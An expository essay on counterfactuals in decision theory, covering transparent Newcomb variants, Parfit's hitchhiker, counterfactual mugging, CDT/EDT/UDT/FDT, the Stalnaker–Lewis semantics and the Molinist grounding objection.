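# Counterfactual and non-existent agents in decision theory

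## What is being asked when we ask what a non-actual agent would do?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires. The textbook answer is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Applying this rule requires *counterfactuals*, statements about what would be the case if something false were true, because an agent can take only one option and needs some view of what the others would have led to. Such statements cause little trouble in ordinary life, but they become difficult when a payoff depends on what somebody would do in circumstances that never arise. Many of the puzzles that philosophers use to study these cases descend from one that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

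### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the large one. The small box is transparent and contains $1,000, while the large box is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a *predictor* (a being, often called Omega, that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast) put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

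People who favour taking both boxes reason that the million is already either there or not, and that either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the large box alone. People who favour taking only the large box point to the expected winnings. Against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes only the large box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson quotes Nozick's report that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", each half thinking the other silly.

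The forecast here concerns a choice that the agent actually makes. In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the large box is full before choosing. The predictor's rule then needs more careful wording. Suppose the predictor tries to fill the large box exactly when the agent will take only that box, but the agent is contrary and takes both boxes on seeing the large one full and only the large one on seeing it empty. The predictor then breaks its own rule whether it fills the box or leaves it empty. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on an explanatory website, concludes that no unconditional rule of this kind can work for every possible agent.

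One way out is to bar contrary agents from the problem by stipulation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, prefer to change what the predictor forecasts. On their principle an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning the way the agent would respond to each thing it might see, and not on the act that finally results. The predictor can then look at the response to one particular sight, and the transparent problem offers two:

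- *Full-box rule*: the predictor fills the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.
- *Empty-box rule*: the predictor fills the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it empty.

The full-box rule is the usual one, and it gives the problem the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she foresees that he will pay her afterwards. Demski (2026), in *coherent care*, allows for either rule, and also for predictors that examine both responses and either require the right one each time or average the two. The rules are easy to confuse. Demski's example begins from the full-box rule, but he then argues for leaving the small box when the large one is empty, which benefits the agent only under the empty-box rule.

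A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive, including those it never receives. Two possible observations and two actions give four policies. Their payoffs with a predictor that never errs are as follows.

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Always leave*: take only the large box, full or empty | Sees full box, gets $1,000,000 | Sees full box, gets $1,000,000 |
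| *Leave if full*: take only the large box if it is full, both if it is empty | Sees full box, gets $1,000,000 | Sees empty box, gets $1,000 |
| *Leave if empty*: take only the large box if it is empty, both if it is full | Sees empty box, gets $0 | Sees full box, gets $1,001,000 |
| *Always take*: take both boxes, full or empty | Sees empty box, gets $1,000 | Sees empty box, gets $1,000 |

The leave-if-empty agent gets the largest sum under the empty-box rule. The predictor works out that this agent would leave the $1,000 if the large box were empty, so it fills the large box. The agent sees $1,001,000 and takes all of it. It never faces an empty box, so it never gives up the $1,000. An always-take agent would do the same if the large box were full, but it gets only $1,000. The $1,000,000 difference comes entirely from what each agent would do if the large box were empty.

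A mirror-image case arises under the full-box rule. Always-take and leave-if-full agents respond the same way to an empty box and differ only in how they respond to a full one. The always-take agent ends up $999,000 poorer because of how it would respond to a full box, which it never sees.

If the predictor occasionally errs, these agents will sometimes face an empty box that a perfect predictor would have filled. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the always-leave agent can expect $990,000 under the full-box rule and the leave-if-full agent $990,010. The extra $10 arises because one time in a hundred the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and the leave-if-full agent takes the $1,000. This is why *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says such agents do slightly better here than in the opaque problem, where they cannot see that the large box is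 empty. Under the empty-box rule, the leave-if-empty agent can expect $990,990, but one time in a hundred it finds the large box empty and has to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Three ways of not being actual

With a perfect predictor, each agent in the table sees only one state of the large box, and its response to the other state is hypothetical. Some hypothetical responses are further from what actually happens than others, and an argument that works for a close one may fail for a more remote one.

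The mildest case is an actual agent in a situation that could have occurred but did not. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, includes a card game as an example. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs give him a reason to be honest, and he is good at reasoning about Alice.

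Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, *p* falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, then had she drawn a high one, Bob would have inferred it from her silence and she would have lost $1. Someone who never shows her card leaves Bob at *p* = ½ and loses 25 cents whichever card she holds. Before the draw, showing low cards has an expected loss of 50 cents, and never showing has an expected loss of 25 cents. Alice has to decide how much weight to give to a high card that she didn't draw only because of how the cards were shuffled.

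Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) replaces the shuffle with a coin. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the coin fell one way. Had it fallen the other way, Omega would have rewarded the agent, provided the agent is the sort who pays when asked. An agent who pays gets "only counterfactual benefit", in Nesov's phrase.

We could change Alice's card and leave Alice exactly as she was, but we cannot do the same when an agent's own choice rules out the situation. If an always-take agent faces a perfect predictor under the full-box rule, supposing that the large box is full contradicts the description of the case. Either the predictor has erred or the agent is not an always-take agent. A full box under this rule is a *conditionally consistent* situation, one that can arise only for agents who would choose in certain ways.

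*Embedded Agency* gives a more general example, an agent who resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor announces. No accurate predictor can announce a forecast to such an agent, so the agent can never hear a forecast and defy it. An agent who isn't defiant in this way is open to manipulation, because the predictor can choose among the forecasts that would come true and announce whichever suits it. The agent can protect itself because it decides how it would respond to each forecast, and the predictor has to choose from those responses. The more accurate the predictor is, the more sharply such cases differ from Alice's. At 99% accuracy, the always-take agent sometimes does meet a full box, and forecasting errors play the same role as the shuffle.

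The most remote case is an agent that never exists. Suppose a predictor works out what a person would choose if she were created, and creates her only if it likes the answer. Alice and the always-take agent exist, so we can examine their habits, reasons and ways of thinking and try to infer how they would respond. For a person who was never created, we have at most a description, which may not settle what she would choose. Whether a detailed enough forecast would itself contain someone who deliberates is a separate question.

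### Four theories in front of a full box

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent maximises E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*], where *U* is utility, *o* is what the agent has observed, and do(*a*) means setting the act to *a* from outside without changing anything the act does not cause. In the opaque problem, neither act affects the probability that the large box is full, so taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher whatever that probability is. The same reasoning applies when the box is transparent. A follower of CDT compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 if she sees that the large box is full, and $1,000 with $0 if she sees that it is empty, so she takes both boxes in either case. She therefore has the always-take policy, and a reliable predictor will almost always show her an empty box.

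*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) says that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it, E[*U* | *a*, *o*]. In the opaque problem, leaving the small box is strong evidence that the large one contains the million, so a follower of EDT leaves it and usually becomes a millionaire. In the transparent problem she can already see the million. If she supposes that she takes both boxes, she infers that the predictor has made a mistake, and has no reason to doubt that the money is there. So she takes both, and the predictor, foreseeing this, will usually have left the large box empty. Defenders of EDT often object that followers of CDT cannot be very rational if they end up poor in the opaque problem. The transparent problem shows that this objection applies to EDT as well.

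*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before one observed anything. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes this as the standpoint of an agent asking what it would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. Under the full-box rule, a follower of UDT who sees a full box takes only that box. Under the empty-box rule, she takes both boxes if the large one is full and leaves the small one if the large one is empty, because leave-if-empty is then the most profitable policy in the table.

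Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because she can always adopt the policy of responding to each observation as an ordinary conditioning agent would, whereas the conditioning agent cannot always imitate her. But to identify the policy that looked best beforehand, she needs prior probabilities that cover every situation she may meet. Demski points out that CDT and EDT need only the beliefs the agent has when she chooses.

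Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), the view that one should choose as though setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed. A *decision procedure* is anything that takes a description of a choice as input and returns an action. They use the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still showed 7336. A good predictor and the agent it predicts are related in the same way.

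So a follower of FDT who sees a full box under the full-box rule reasons that if her procedure returned "take both" when she saw a full box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. She compares roughly $990,000 for taking only the large box with $11,000 for taking both, and so takes only the large one. She is supposing that a fixed computation has an output that it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to evaluate such suppositions, and they regard this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

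According to MacDermott and colleagues, UDT and FDT differ from the other two because their agents still take the possibility of an empty box into account after seeing a full one. A version of CDT that selects whole policies, and does not condition on what the agent has seen, also takes only the large box in the transparent problem, without referring to shared computations. FDT's appeal to computation makes a difference in other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical programs, where the policy-selecting version of CDT defects and FDT leads to cooperation.

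### Having an answer and having a use for it

Disputes about these cases often mix two questions. One is whether there is a fact about what the agent would do in the situation that does not arise. The other is whether any such fact should affect the choice the agent faces now.

The first question is what the agent would in fact do. In the full-box game that Arbital describes, everyone who has seen a full large box has taken only that box. Some of those who saw an empty box were indignant, believing that they would have done the same. Arbital comments that, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases anyone can test, these people are probably wrong about themselves. That inference is reasonable, but it goes well beyond the evidence. Whenever the predictor expects an agent to take both boxes, it leaves the large box empty, so nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a full one.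 The only forecasts that have been tested are those that an agent would take just the large box. This difficulty applies to real people but not to the four agents in the table, whose responses are stipulated.

People can agree on what an agent would have done and still disagree about whether it is relevant to what she should do now. A follower of CDT who faces an empty large box under the full-box rule may know that she would have taken both boxes had it been full. She may grant that this is why she is poor, and that she would have paid beforehand to bind herself to act otherwise. She denies only that any of this gives her a reason to leave money behind once the boxes are in front of her. Demski quotes William MacAskill, a critic of FDT, who allows for this position when he says that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who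 cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. A causal decision theorist can answer that binding oneself in advance changes the forecast, while acting now does not. Demski objects to MacAskill's division of labour for a different reason. He takes an agent to be a collection of decisions that share a purpose, and thinks good advice should not make those decisions work against one another. Both sides accept the arithmetic of the table but disagree about whether an agent who has seen the boxes should still be choosing a row.

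Someone can also deny that there is a fact about what the non-actual agent would do and still care about the forecast. The forecast is an actual event, and an agent can lose $1,000,000 because of what a predictor believes about her, whether or not anything makes that belief true. But the case for leaving the small box depends on the predictor being accurate, and under the empty-box rule that includes accuracy about how people who see a full box would respond to an empty one. If nothing settles how they would respond, there is nothing for the predictor to be accurate about, and no real person could be said to have the policy that earns $1,001,000 in the table.

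## Is there a fact about what someone would have chosen?

Philosophers have two standard accounts of what makes a counterfactual true, and so of what could make a forecast of someone's choice accurate if they never face that choice. The difference is easiest to see with a coin, because a coin has no character or intentions.

### The coin that stayed in a pocket

Both accounts use *possible worlds*, complete ways that things could have been. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C is true in the world most similar to the actual world among those where A is true. David Lewis objected in 1973 that there may be no single most similar world. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and neither seems the smaller change. Lewis instead counted the counterfactual as true when some world where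 A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts are closer than they look. Hájek points out in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that if there is always a set of most similar A-worlds, Lewis requires C to hold in all of them, while Stalnaker assumes that the set has only one member. Both accounts make a counterfactual trivially true when A is impossible, so neither distinguishes good counterpossibles from bad ones.

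They disagree about *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either A would have led to C or A would have led to not-C. With □→ standing for "if … were the case, … would be the case", the principle is

(A □→ C) ∨ (A □→ ¬C).

On Stalnaker's account, there is one closest world where A is true, and C is either true or false in that world. So either "if A were true, C would be true" or "if A were true, C would be false" always holds. On Lewis's account, several worlds where A is true can be equally close, and neither conditional holds when C is true in some of the closest ones and false in others.

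If a fair coin stays in its owner's pocket, worlds where she tosses it and gets heads seem exactly as close as worlds where she gets tails. Lewis therefore counts "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" as both false. Stalnaker's original account makes one of them true, though nothing seems to favour either. In 1981 he changed the account so that the choice of closest world can be arbitrary. A counterfactual is then true if it is true on every admissible choice, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. The heads and tails counterfactuals are each indeterminate, but "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true, because each choice makes one of the two true.

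People's judgements of probability give Stalnaker some support. The natural answer to how likely it is that the coin would have landed heads is 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses this answer against theories on which a counterfactual is true only if its antecedent guarantees its consequent, since they put the probability at zero. Lewis has the same problem if "it would have landed heads" is false. But Stalnaker's followers still have to explain what it means to be half confident of something that has no truth value.

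Some philosophers, including John Hawthorne and Orri Stefánsson, accept that there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed. They posit *counterfacts*, basic facts about what would have happened that do not depend on anything about the actual world. Hájek finds these mysterious and far too numerous. There would have to be one for every supposition, and since each could presumably have been different, there would also have to be counterfacts about what it would have been instead. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), he also resists comparing claims about what would have happened to claims about the future. Someone who predicts heads before a toss only has to wait for an ordinary event to make the prediction true or false, but no such event occurs if the coin stays in a pocket.

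Determinism doesn't supply the missing fact either. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington's point that the supposition "you had tossed the coin" is too vague for deterministic laws to imply a result. The laws would imply one only for a toss described down to the smallest detail, and nothing determines which such toss would have taken place.

### A choice that nobody faced

Unlike a coin, a person has a character, which might break the tie. Suppose a woman who is honest and grateful by temperament never gets lost in the desert, as Parfit's hitchhiker does, and we ask whether she would have paid her rescuer if she had. A world where she pays seems closer to the actual world than one where she refuses, because paying is in character for her.

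How much this settles depends on what counts as similarity. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that overall resemblance gives the wrong answers. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, but a world where the button fails and no war follows is far more like ours than one destroyed by missiles. Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking what matters for similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature comes first, then matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing.

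On this ranking, the relevant worlds match ours until shortly before the woman would have got lost, and then develop according to the laws of nature. If those laws and her state of mind guarantee that she pays, then she would have paid. If they leave some chance that she refuses, some worlds where she refuses seem as close to ours as those where she pays. Her character makes payment more likely, but it doesn't obviously rule out the worlds where she refuses.

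### From "might" to "would"

Hájek thinks that any such chance makes "she would have paid" false. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his argument with the sentence "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally". Quantum mechanics gives a minute chance that all the air in the office would tunnel outside. So if I were in my office, the air might tunnel outside and I might not breathe normally, which seems to contradict the claim that I would. Almost any event has some such chance of not happening, so Hájek concludes that most ordinary "would" statements are false.

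One reply is that "might" and "would" do not conflict here. Lewis took "if A, it might be that C" to mean that "if A, it would be that not-C" is false. Defenders of conditional excluded middle usually take it to mean that, for all we know, C would have happened if A had. Stefánsson argues that a chance of failure shows only that we cannot know the "would" statement, which may still be true because of a counterfact. Alexander Kocurek thinks that a "would" statement and the opposing "might" statement cannot both be settled as true, and concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled rather than false.

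Karen Lewis argues instead that "would" statements are true by the standards of ordinary conversation, in which people ignore remote possibilities like tunnelling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics reply that she must either reject the physics on the chance of tunnelling or deny, against intuition, that something with a chance of happening might happen.

Hannes Leitgeb counts "if A had happened, C would have happened" as true when the chance of C given A is very high, even if it is below 1. Most everyday counterfactuals then remain true, but he has to give up the rule that if A would lead to each of two things, it would lead to both. If a lottery with a million tickets had been held, each ticket would have had a 999,999 in a million chance of losing, so "this ticket would have lost" is true of each one on Leitgeb's account. With the rule, these statements would together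 imply that every ticket would have lost, though one was bound to win.

These replies are most convincing about air molecules, where we can reasonably ignore a chance of one in many trillions. But the chance that a person would refuse to pay is often 10% or 30%, which no ordinary standard allows us to ignore. So we can reject Hájek's general scepticism and still accept what he says about many choices that people never faced. To answer him about those choices, we would need either counterfacts or a reason to think that character does more than make some choices more likely than others.

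### What God knew about Keilah

Theologians argued about this question in the 1580s, when Jesuits and Dominicans began to dispute how God can direct history if people act freely, meaning that nothing determines their acts in advance. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, and arranges circumstances accordingly.

The Jesuits called God's knowledge of what a person would freely do *middle knowledge*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* explains the name by placing it between two older categories. God's natural knowledge covers what is necessary or possible, which he does not control. His free knowledge covers what actually exists, which depends on what he decides to create. Middle knowledge, like free knowledge, covers contingent matters, but God does not decide them, and he has to know them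 before he can use them in deciding what to create.

The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story from the first book of Samuel. David was staying in the town of Keilah when he heard that King Saul planned to besiege it. He asked God whether Saul would come, and whether the townsmen would hand him over. God answered yes to both. David left, so neither happened. The Jesuits inferred that God knew two counterfactuals: that if David stayed, Saul would besiege Keilah, and that if Saul did so, the townsmen would surrender David.

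In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1977) asks what could have made these statements true and finds no adequate answer. An ordinary prediction is true because the event later happens, but the siege of Keilah never happened. David's staying would not have logically required Saul to attack. If it and other features of the situation had causally required him to, Saul would not have acted freely. The remaining candidates are Saul's intention to attack and the townsmen's character, which may well have been cowardly and ungrateful. But a free agent may act out of character or drop an intention, so Adams concludes that these facts support only the claim that Saul would *probably* have besieged the city and the townsmen would *probably* have surrendered David. A prudent man could act on that probability, but the Jesuits claimed that God knew infallibly what would have happened.

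Philosophers now call this the *grounding objection*. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, argued against it that "If David stayed, Saul would besiege the city" and "If David stayed, Saul would not besiege the city" are contradictories, so one of them must be true. This is conditional excluded middle again. Adams answers, as Suárez's Dominican opponent Diego Alvarez had, that to contradict a conditional one must deny the whole conditional, not just its second half. We can deny both statements by saying that if David had stayed, Saul might or might not have besieged the city.

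Some modern followers of Molina reply that the Bizet and Verdi case is a poor guide to free choices, because two things could change in that case, the nationality of either composer, whereas a person with one choice to make either does the thing or does not. This reply doesn't help much, because only one thing is open in the coin case too, whether the coin lands heads, and the tie remains.

Molina thought God's mind was so perfect that it could know with certainty even what is uncertain in itself. Suárez and Adams reject this because no mind, however good, can know a truth that doesn't exist. Likewise, a predictor such as Omega could have unlimited intelligence and perfect information about the actual world and still not know what someone would have chosen, if the facts about that world don't settle the question.

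Alvin Plantinga revived the theory in the 1970s and defended it with the Stalnaker and Lewis semantics. On his version, "If David had stayed, Saul would have attacked" is true if some world where David stays and Saul attacks is more similar to the actual world than any where David stays and Saul does not attack. Adams replies that this only restates the problem. Among worlds where David stays, the most similar overall may well be one where Saul holds off and the later history of Israel goes on much as it did, but that is no reason to conclude that Saul would have held off. If we count only similarity of character, we are again relying on character as the ground, which Adams has already found too weak.

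His second objection to Plantinga is about timing. God is supposed to consult these truths when deciding which world to make actual, but similarity to the actual world cannot make any of them true until it is settled which world is actual. The objection does not apply to a human predictor, who works inside a world that already exists.

Plantinga later replied that he was more confident that some of these counterfactuals are true than that every truth needs the sort of ground Adams asked for. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the “Grounding Objection”*, develops this reply, arguing that it is far from evident that such statements need anything to make them true. Others have argued that middle knowledge is no more problematic than foreknowledge, which many people accept. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, rejects this comparison, and Adams's distinction between the two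 seems to support him, since foreknowledge has a future event to match.

The replies show that nobody has refuted middle knowledge outright. But anyone who accepts ungrounded truths about Saul should presumably also accept a definite, unknowable truth about how the coin would have landed, which few people find believable.

### Creatures whom God never makes

Molina's theory also covers people who will never exist and so, unlike Saul, have no intentions for God to inspect. Suárez said that such a person still has "possible being" in God, who could make her, and that she has either the property of being someone who would freely do a given act in a given situation or the property of being someone who would freely refrain. Nothing else about her or her surroundings determines which she has. Adams says that he has no conception of such a property, though he concedes that it is hard to refute someone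 who claims to understand it. He also suggests a version without merely possible beings, in which God's idea of the person exists and might have the property that anything fitting it would freely do the act. But then what she would do depends on God's idea rather than on her, which seems to threaten her freedom.

Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, instead appeals to Lewis's *modal realism*, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so what happens in them can make the counterfactuals true. Few philosophers accept modal realism, and it is unclear how it would break the tie when some of the equally close worlds contain a creature who pays and others contain one who refuses, since all of those worlds would be real. *Could God Know What I Would Freely Do?* (2008) argues against grounding the answer in either the essence of a possible agent or the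 nearest possible world.

Adams says in *An anti-Molinist argument* (1991) that if God uses truths about what a person would choose in deciding whom to create, those truths must be explanatorily prior to the person's existence and choices. He argues that this undermines the freedom that Molinism was meant to protect. Craig objects in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument* that "explanatory priority" may change its meaning during the argument.

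Much of the difficulty goes away if we only make claims about chances. "Anyone built to this design would have a 0.7 chance of paying" is about a design, and it can be true even if no one is ever built to it. It also avoids the worry about God's ideas, because it leaves a person built to that design free to pay or refuse. We can't conclude from it what a particular person would do, but there may be no more to say about someone who never exists.

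### Supposing that someone chooses differently

Unlike a predictor, who supposes a situation and asks what the agent would do, an agent weighing her options supposes an act and asks what would follow. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a separate problem with this second kind of supposition in *Why would you do that?* (2019). Suppose that you will choose B because you have every reason to. To compare B with A, you have to consider what would happen if you chose A. Would you then have different beliefs and desires that made A the sensible choice, or would you choose A against the beliefs and desires you have?

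Someone asks Professor Procrastinate to write a review. He knows that if he accepts he will never finish it, and he can't control his future motivation, so he rationally declines. Suppose he had accepted, and that accepting made sense given his beliefs and desires. He would then have believed that he was going to finish, most likely because he had a stronger sense of duty and really was going to. Accepting would then have turned out well, so decision theory wrongly implies that the actual professor should accept. It does so because the supposition gives him a motivation he lacks.

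If motives vary like this, so that every supposed act comes with the beliefs and desires that would justify it, then whatever anyone did would have maximised her expected utility. This is also odd, because people can surely make choices that don't maximise it.

The alternative is to hold the professor's mind fixed. He then accepts while still knowing that he won't finish, as if through some glitch in his brain, and would presumably withdraw as soon as he noticed. Schwarz's example is someone who is afraid of heights and has every reason to stay away from a cliff edge. If a glitch sent her towards it, she would quickly turn back, puzzled, and go to see a doctor. When we ask how good it would be to go to the edge, we aren't asking about that case. Saying that there is some chance of each alternative doesn't help either, because it combines the problems of both.

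A commenter called Dmitri suggests that we hold fixed the agent's beliefs and desires, the fact that she has some reason for what she does, and the fact that this reason keeps motivating her until she has done it. The walker would then not turn round. Schwarz asks what happens if she has no reason for going. She would still be walking to the edge for nothing, and would either notice her bizarre mistake or have lost the ability to reflect on what she is doing.

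A similar dilemma arises if the laws of nature are deterministic, because had you chosen differently, either some law would have failed or the universe would have started differently. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* shows how supposing that a law would have failed can mislead CDT. An agent is certain that no law of nature ever fails. Bet *a* pays $10 if none does and nothing otherwise, while bet *b* pays $1 if none does and $11 otherwise. She should obviously take *a*. But if she is going to take *a*, and a different choice would have required a law to fail, then *b* would have brought her $11 instead of $10. If she is going to take *b*, then *a* would have brought her nothing instead of $1. CDT therefore recommends *b* in either case. Gallow's solution revises the logic of counterfactuals so that neither the laws nor the past would have been different.

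A predictor avoids most of Schwarz's dilemma. To predict how the professor would respond to an invitation, it can keep his psychology fixed and suppose only that an invitation arrives. The agent has a harder task, because she has to evaluate acts that her own psychology makes her unlikely to choose.

### Valuing an act when nothing settles its outcome

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Brian Hedden among those who think that "counterfactual decision theory" would be a better name for CDT. On Hedden's theory, an agent should judge an act by the outcomes that would be likely if she performed it, and where this departs from what the act would *cause*, the counterfactuals decide. It matters a good deal what "likely" applies to. Gallow gives the formula that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and also Stalnaker, proposed for CDT:

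U(*x*) = Σ Pr(*x* □→ *o*) × D(*o*).

Here D(*o*) is the desirability of outcome *o*, and Pr(*x* □→ *o*) is the agent's confidence that *o* would result if she did *x*. On this reading, "likely" describes her confidence in a plain counterfactual.

Hájek describes a case that raises a problem for the formula. A psychopath is considering whether to connect a doomsday device that will kill billions of people if a fair coin lands heads. If Lewis is right, "billions would die" and "nobody would die" are both false. An agent who knows this gives each a probability of zero, so every term in the sum is zero, and connecting the device gets the same value as a harmless act with an unimportant outcome. If Stalnaker is right, both are indeterminate. The formula gives a sensible result if she gives each a probability of one half, but she would then be half confident of statements she thinks have no truth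 value.

The problem disappears if "likely" describes the chance that the outcome would have. "If he connected the device, there would be a 0.5 chance that billions would die" is true on every account above. An agent who knows the chances can weight each outcome by its chance given the act, and if she is unsure of them, she can average over the possibilities. Hájek recommends such weights for moral theory and would drop plain counterfactuals altogether. So a theory like Hedden's can handle indeterminacy if its counterfactuals are about chances, but if it depends on which outcome would definitely have occurred, it gives the wrong answer or none in many of the cases where an agent most needs advice.

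### An agent with a 0.7 chance of paying

Suppose that the reward in Nesov's counterfactual mugging is $10,000, that the coin has landed so that Omega never asks for the $100, and that the agent would have had a 0.7 chance of paying if asked. The accounts then have the following implications.

| Account | "It would have paid" | "Its chance of paying would have been 0.7" |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker (1968) | True or false, with nothing to show which | True |
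| Stalnaker (1981) | Indeterminate | True |
| Lewis | False, as is "it would have refused" | True |
| Counterfacts | True or false, as a basic fact | True |
| Hájek | False, as is "it would have refused" | True |

Hájek directly defines the statement in the last column as true when the chance of paying, given that Omega asks, was 0.7 shortly before the coin toss determined whether Omega would ask. A plain "would" statement is the special case in which that chance is 1.

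If Omega's rule is to reward the agent if and only if it *would* have paid, Omega cannot apply the rule as people usually intend it on most of these accounts. On Lewis's account, the agent gets nothing, but it would also get nothing under the opposite rule, which rewards those who would have refused. Omega can easily follow a rule about chances instead. For example, it might draw lots and give the reward with probability 0.7, or it might reward any agent whose chance of paying is above one half.

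Omega's choice of rule affects how much an unreliable payer can expect to win. Before the coin falls, an agent that is certain to pay can expect ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 under either rule. An agent with a 0.7 chance of paying can expect 0.7 times as much, $3,465, if Omega draws lots. Under the one-half rule it can expect ½ × $10,000 − ½ × 0.7 × $100 = $4,965, which is $15 more than the reliable payer gets, because it collects the full reward and sometimes keeps its $100. A description of the problem therefore has to say how Omega treats agents who might go either way, and Omega then needs to know only the agent's chance of paying.

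Knowing an agent's chance of paying is not enough to support every claim people make about predictors. Suppose Omega asks for money from agents who each have a 0.7 chance of paying. If it always forecasts that they will pay, it will be right about 70% of the time. To be right 99% of the time about such agents, it would have to know something beyond the chance, such as what they are actually going to do. When Omega never asks, the agent neither pays nor refuses, so only a believer in counterfacts can say that the forecast is right or wrong in the same sense. A predictor that relies on chances can still be right 99% of the time if nearly all the agents it meets have at least a 0.99 chance of acting one way. Stories about reliable predictors seem to presuppose agents like these, for whom the difference between "would probably" and "would" has little effect on the payoffs.

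This solution assumes that there is a chance of the agent's paying. Hájek allows that we might question whether free actions have chances, but answers that we can still speak of the chances of various results *given* an action. Those chances are enough for someone deciding what to do, but Omega needs the chance of the action itself, given that it asks, which Hájek leaves open to question.

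## What would an agent do in a situation that its own choice rules out?

The probability that an agent pays if asked is normally the probability that it is asked and pays, divided by the probability that it is asked. Omega can use this ratio in the counterfactual mugging because a coin toss gives it a real chance of asking for the money. If something about the agent makes the situation impossible, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. This happens in Parfit's hitchhiker when the driver's predictions are never wrong.

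### A driver who is never wrong

A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A passing driver will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her when they arrive, and once they are there she can't make him pay. Chris Leong analyses the case in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A hitchhiker who pays in town loses 50 units of utility, while one who would never pay loses 1,000,000, because the driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert.

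Leong reports a consensus on LessWrong that the hitchhiker ought to pay, but finds the problem surprisingly hard to define. Before the driver decides whether to take him, she has to work out what he would do in town. For some hitchhikers, this question leads to a contradiction:

1. The driver never errs, so anyone she takes to town pays her there.
2. This hitchhiker never pays.
3. So he is not in town.
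4. To ask what he would do in town, we suppose that he is in town.
5. On that supposition, he both is and is not in town.

In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, a rule called the *principle of explosion*. From "he is in town" we can infer "he is in town or he pays", and since he is not in town, it follows that he pays. We can prove in the same way that he refuses, so this reasoning can't tell the driver what he would do.

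Leong credits an earlier discussion by the contributor cousin_it, who pointed out that inconsistent situations can produce *spurious counterfactuals*, conditionals that an agent can prove but that mislead it about its options.

The argument from explosion also applies beyond hitchhikers. A comment on *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI that has defected in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin and won $1,000. We know that the AI defects given its inputs, so "if you had cooperated" contradicts what we know. From this contradiction, we can prove both that its twin would also have cooperated and the AI would have won $1,000,000, and that its twin would still have defected and the AI would have won nothing.

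If this argument were sound, every option that a deterministic agent doesn't take would be incoherent. The argument wrongly keeps everything we know while adding a supposition that conflicts with it. In ordinary life we give up one of our assumptions, so we need to know which one to give up here. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, for example, the closest world where the non-payer is in town may well be one where the driver has misjudged him.

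We face the same choice when we imagine the always-take agent from the transparent Newcomb problem seeing a full box. Leong argues in *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* that we have to relax at least one of the problem's assumptions to ask about this agent at all. Leong thinks social convention, not mathematics, determines which relaxed versions still count as the same problem.

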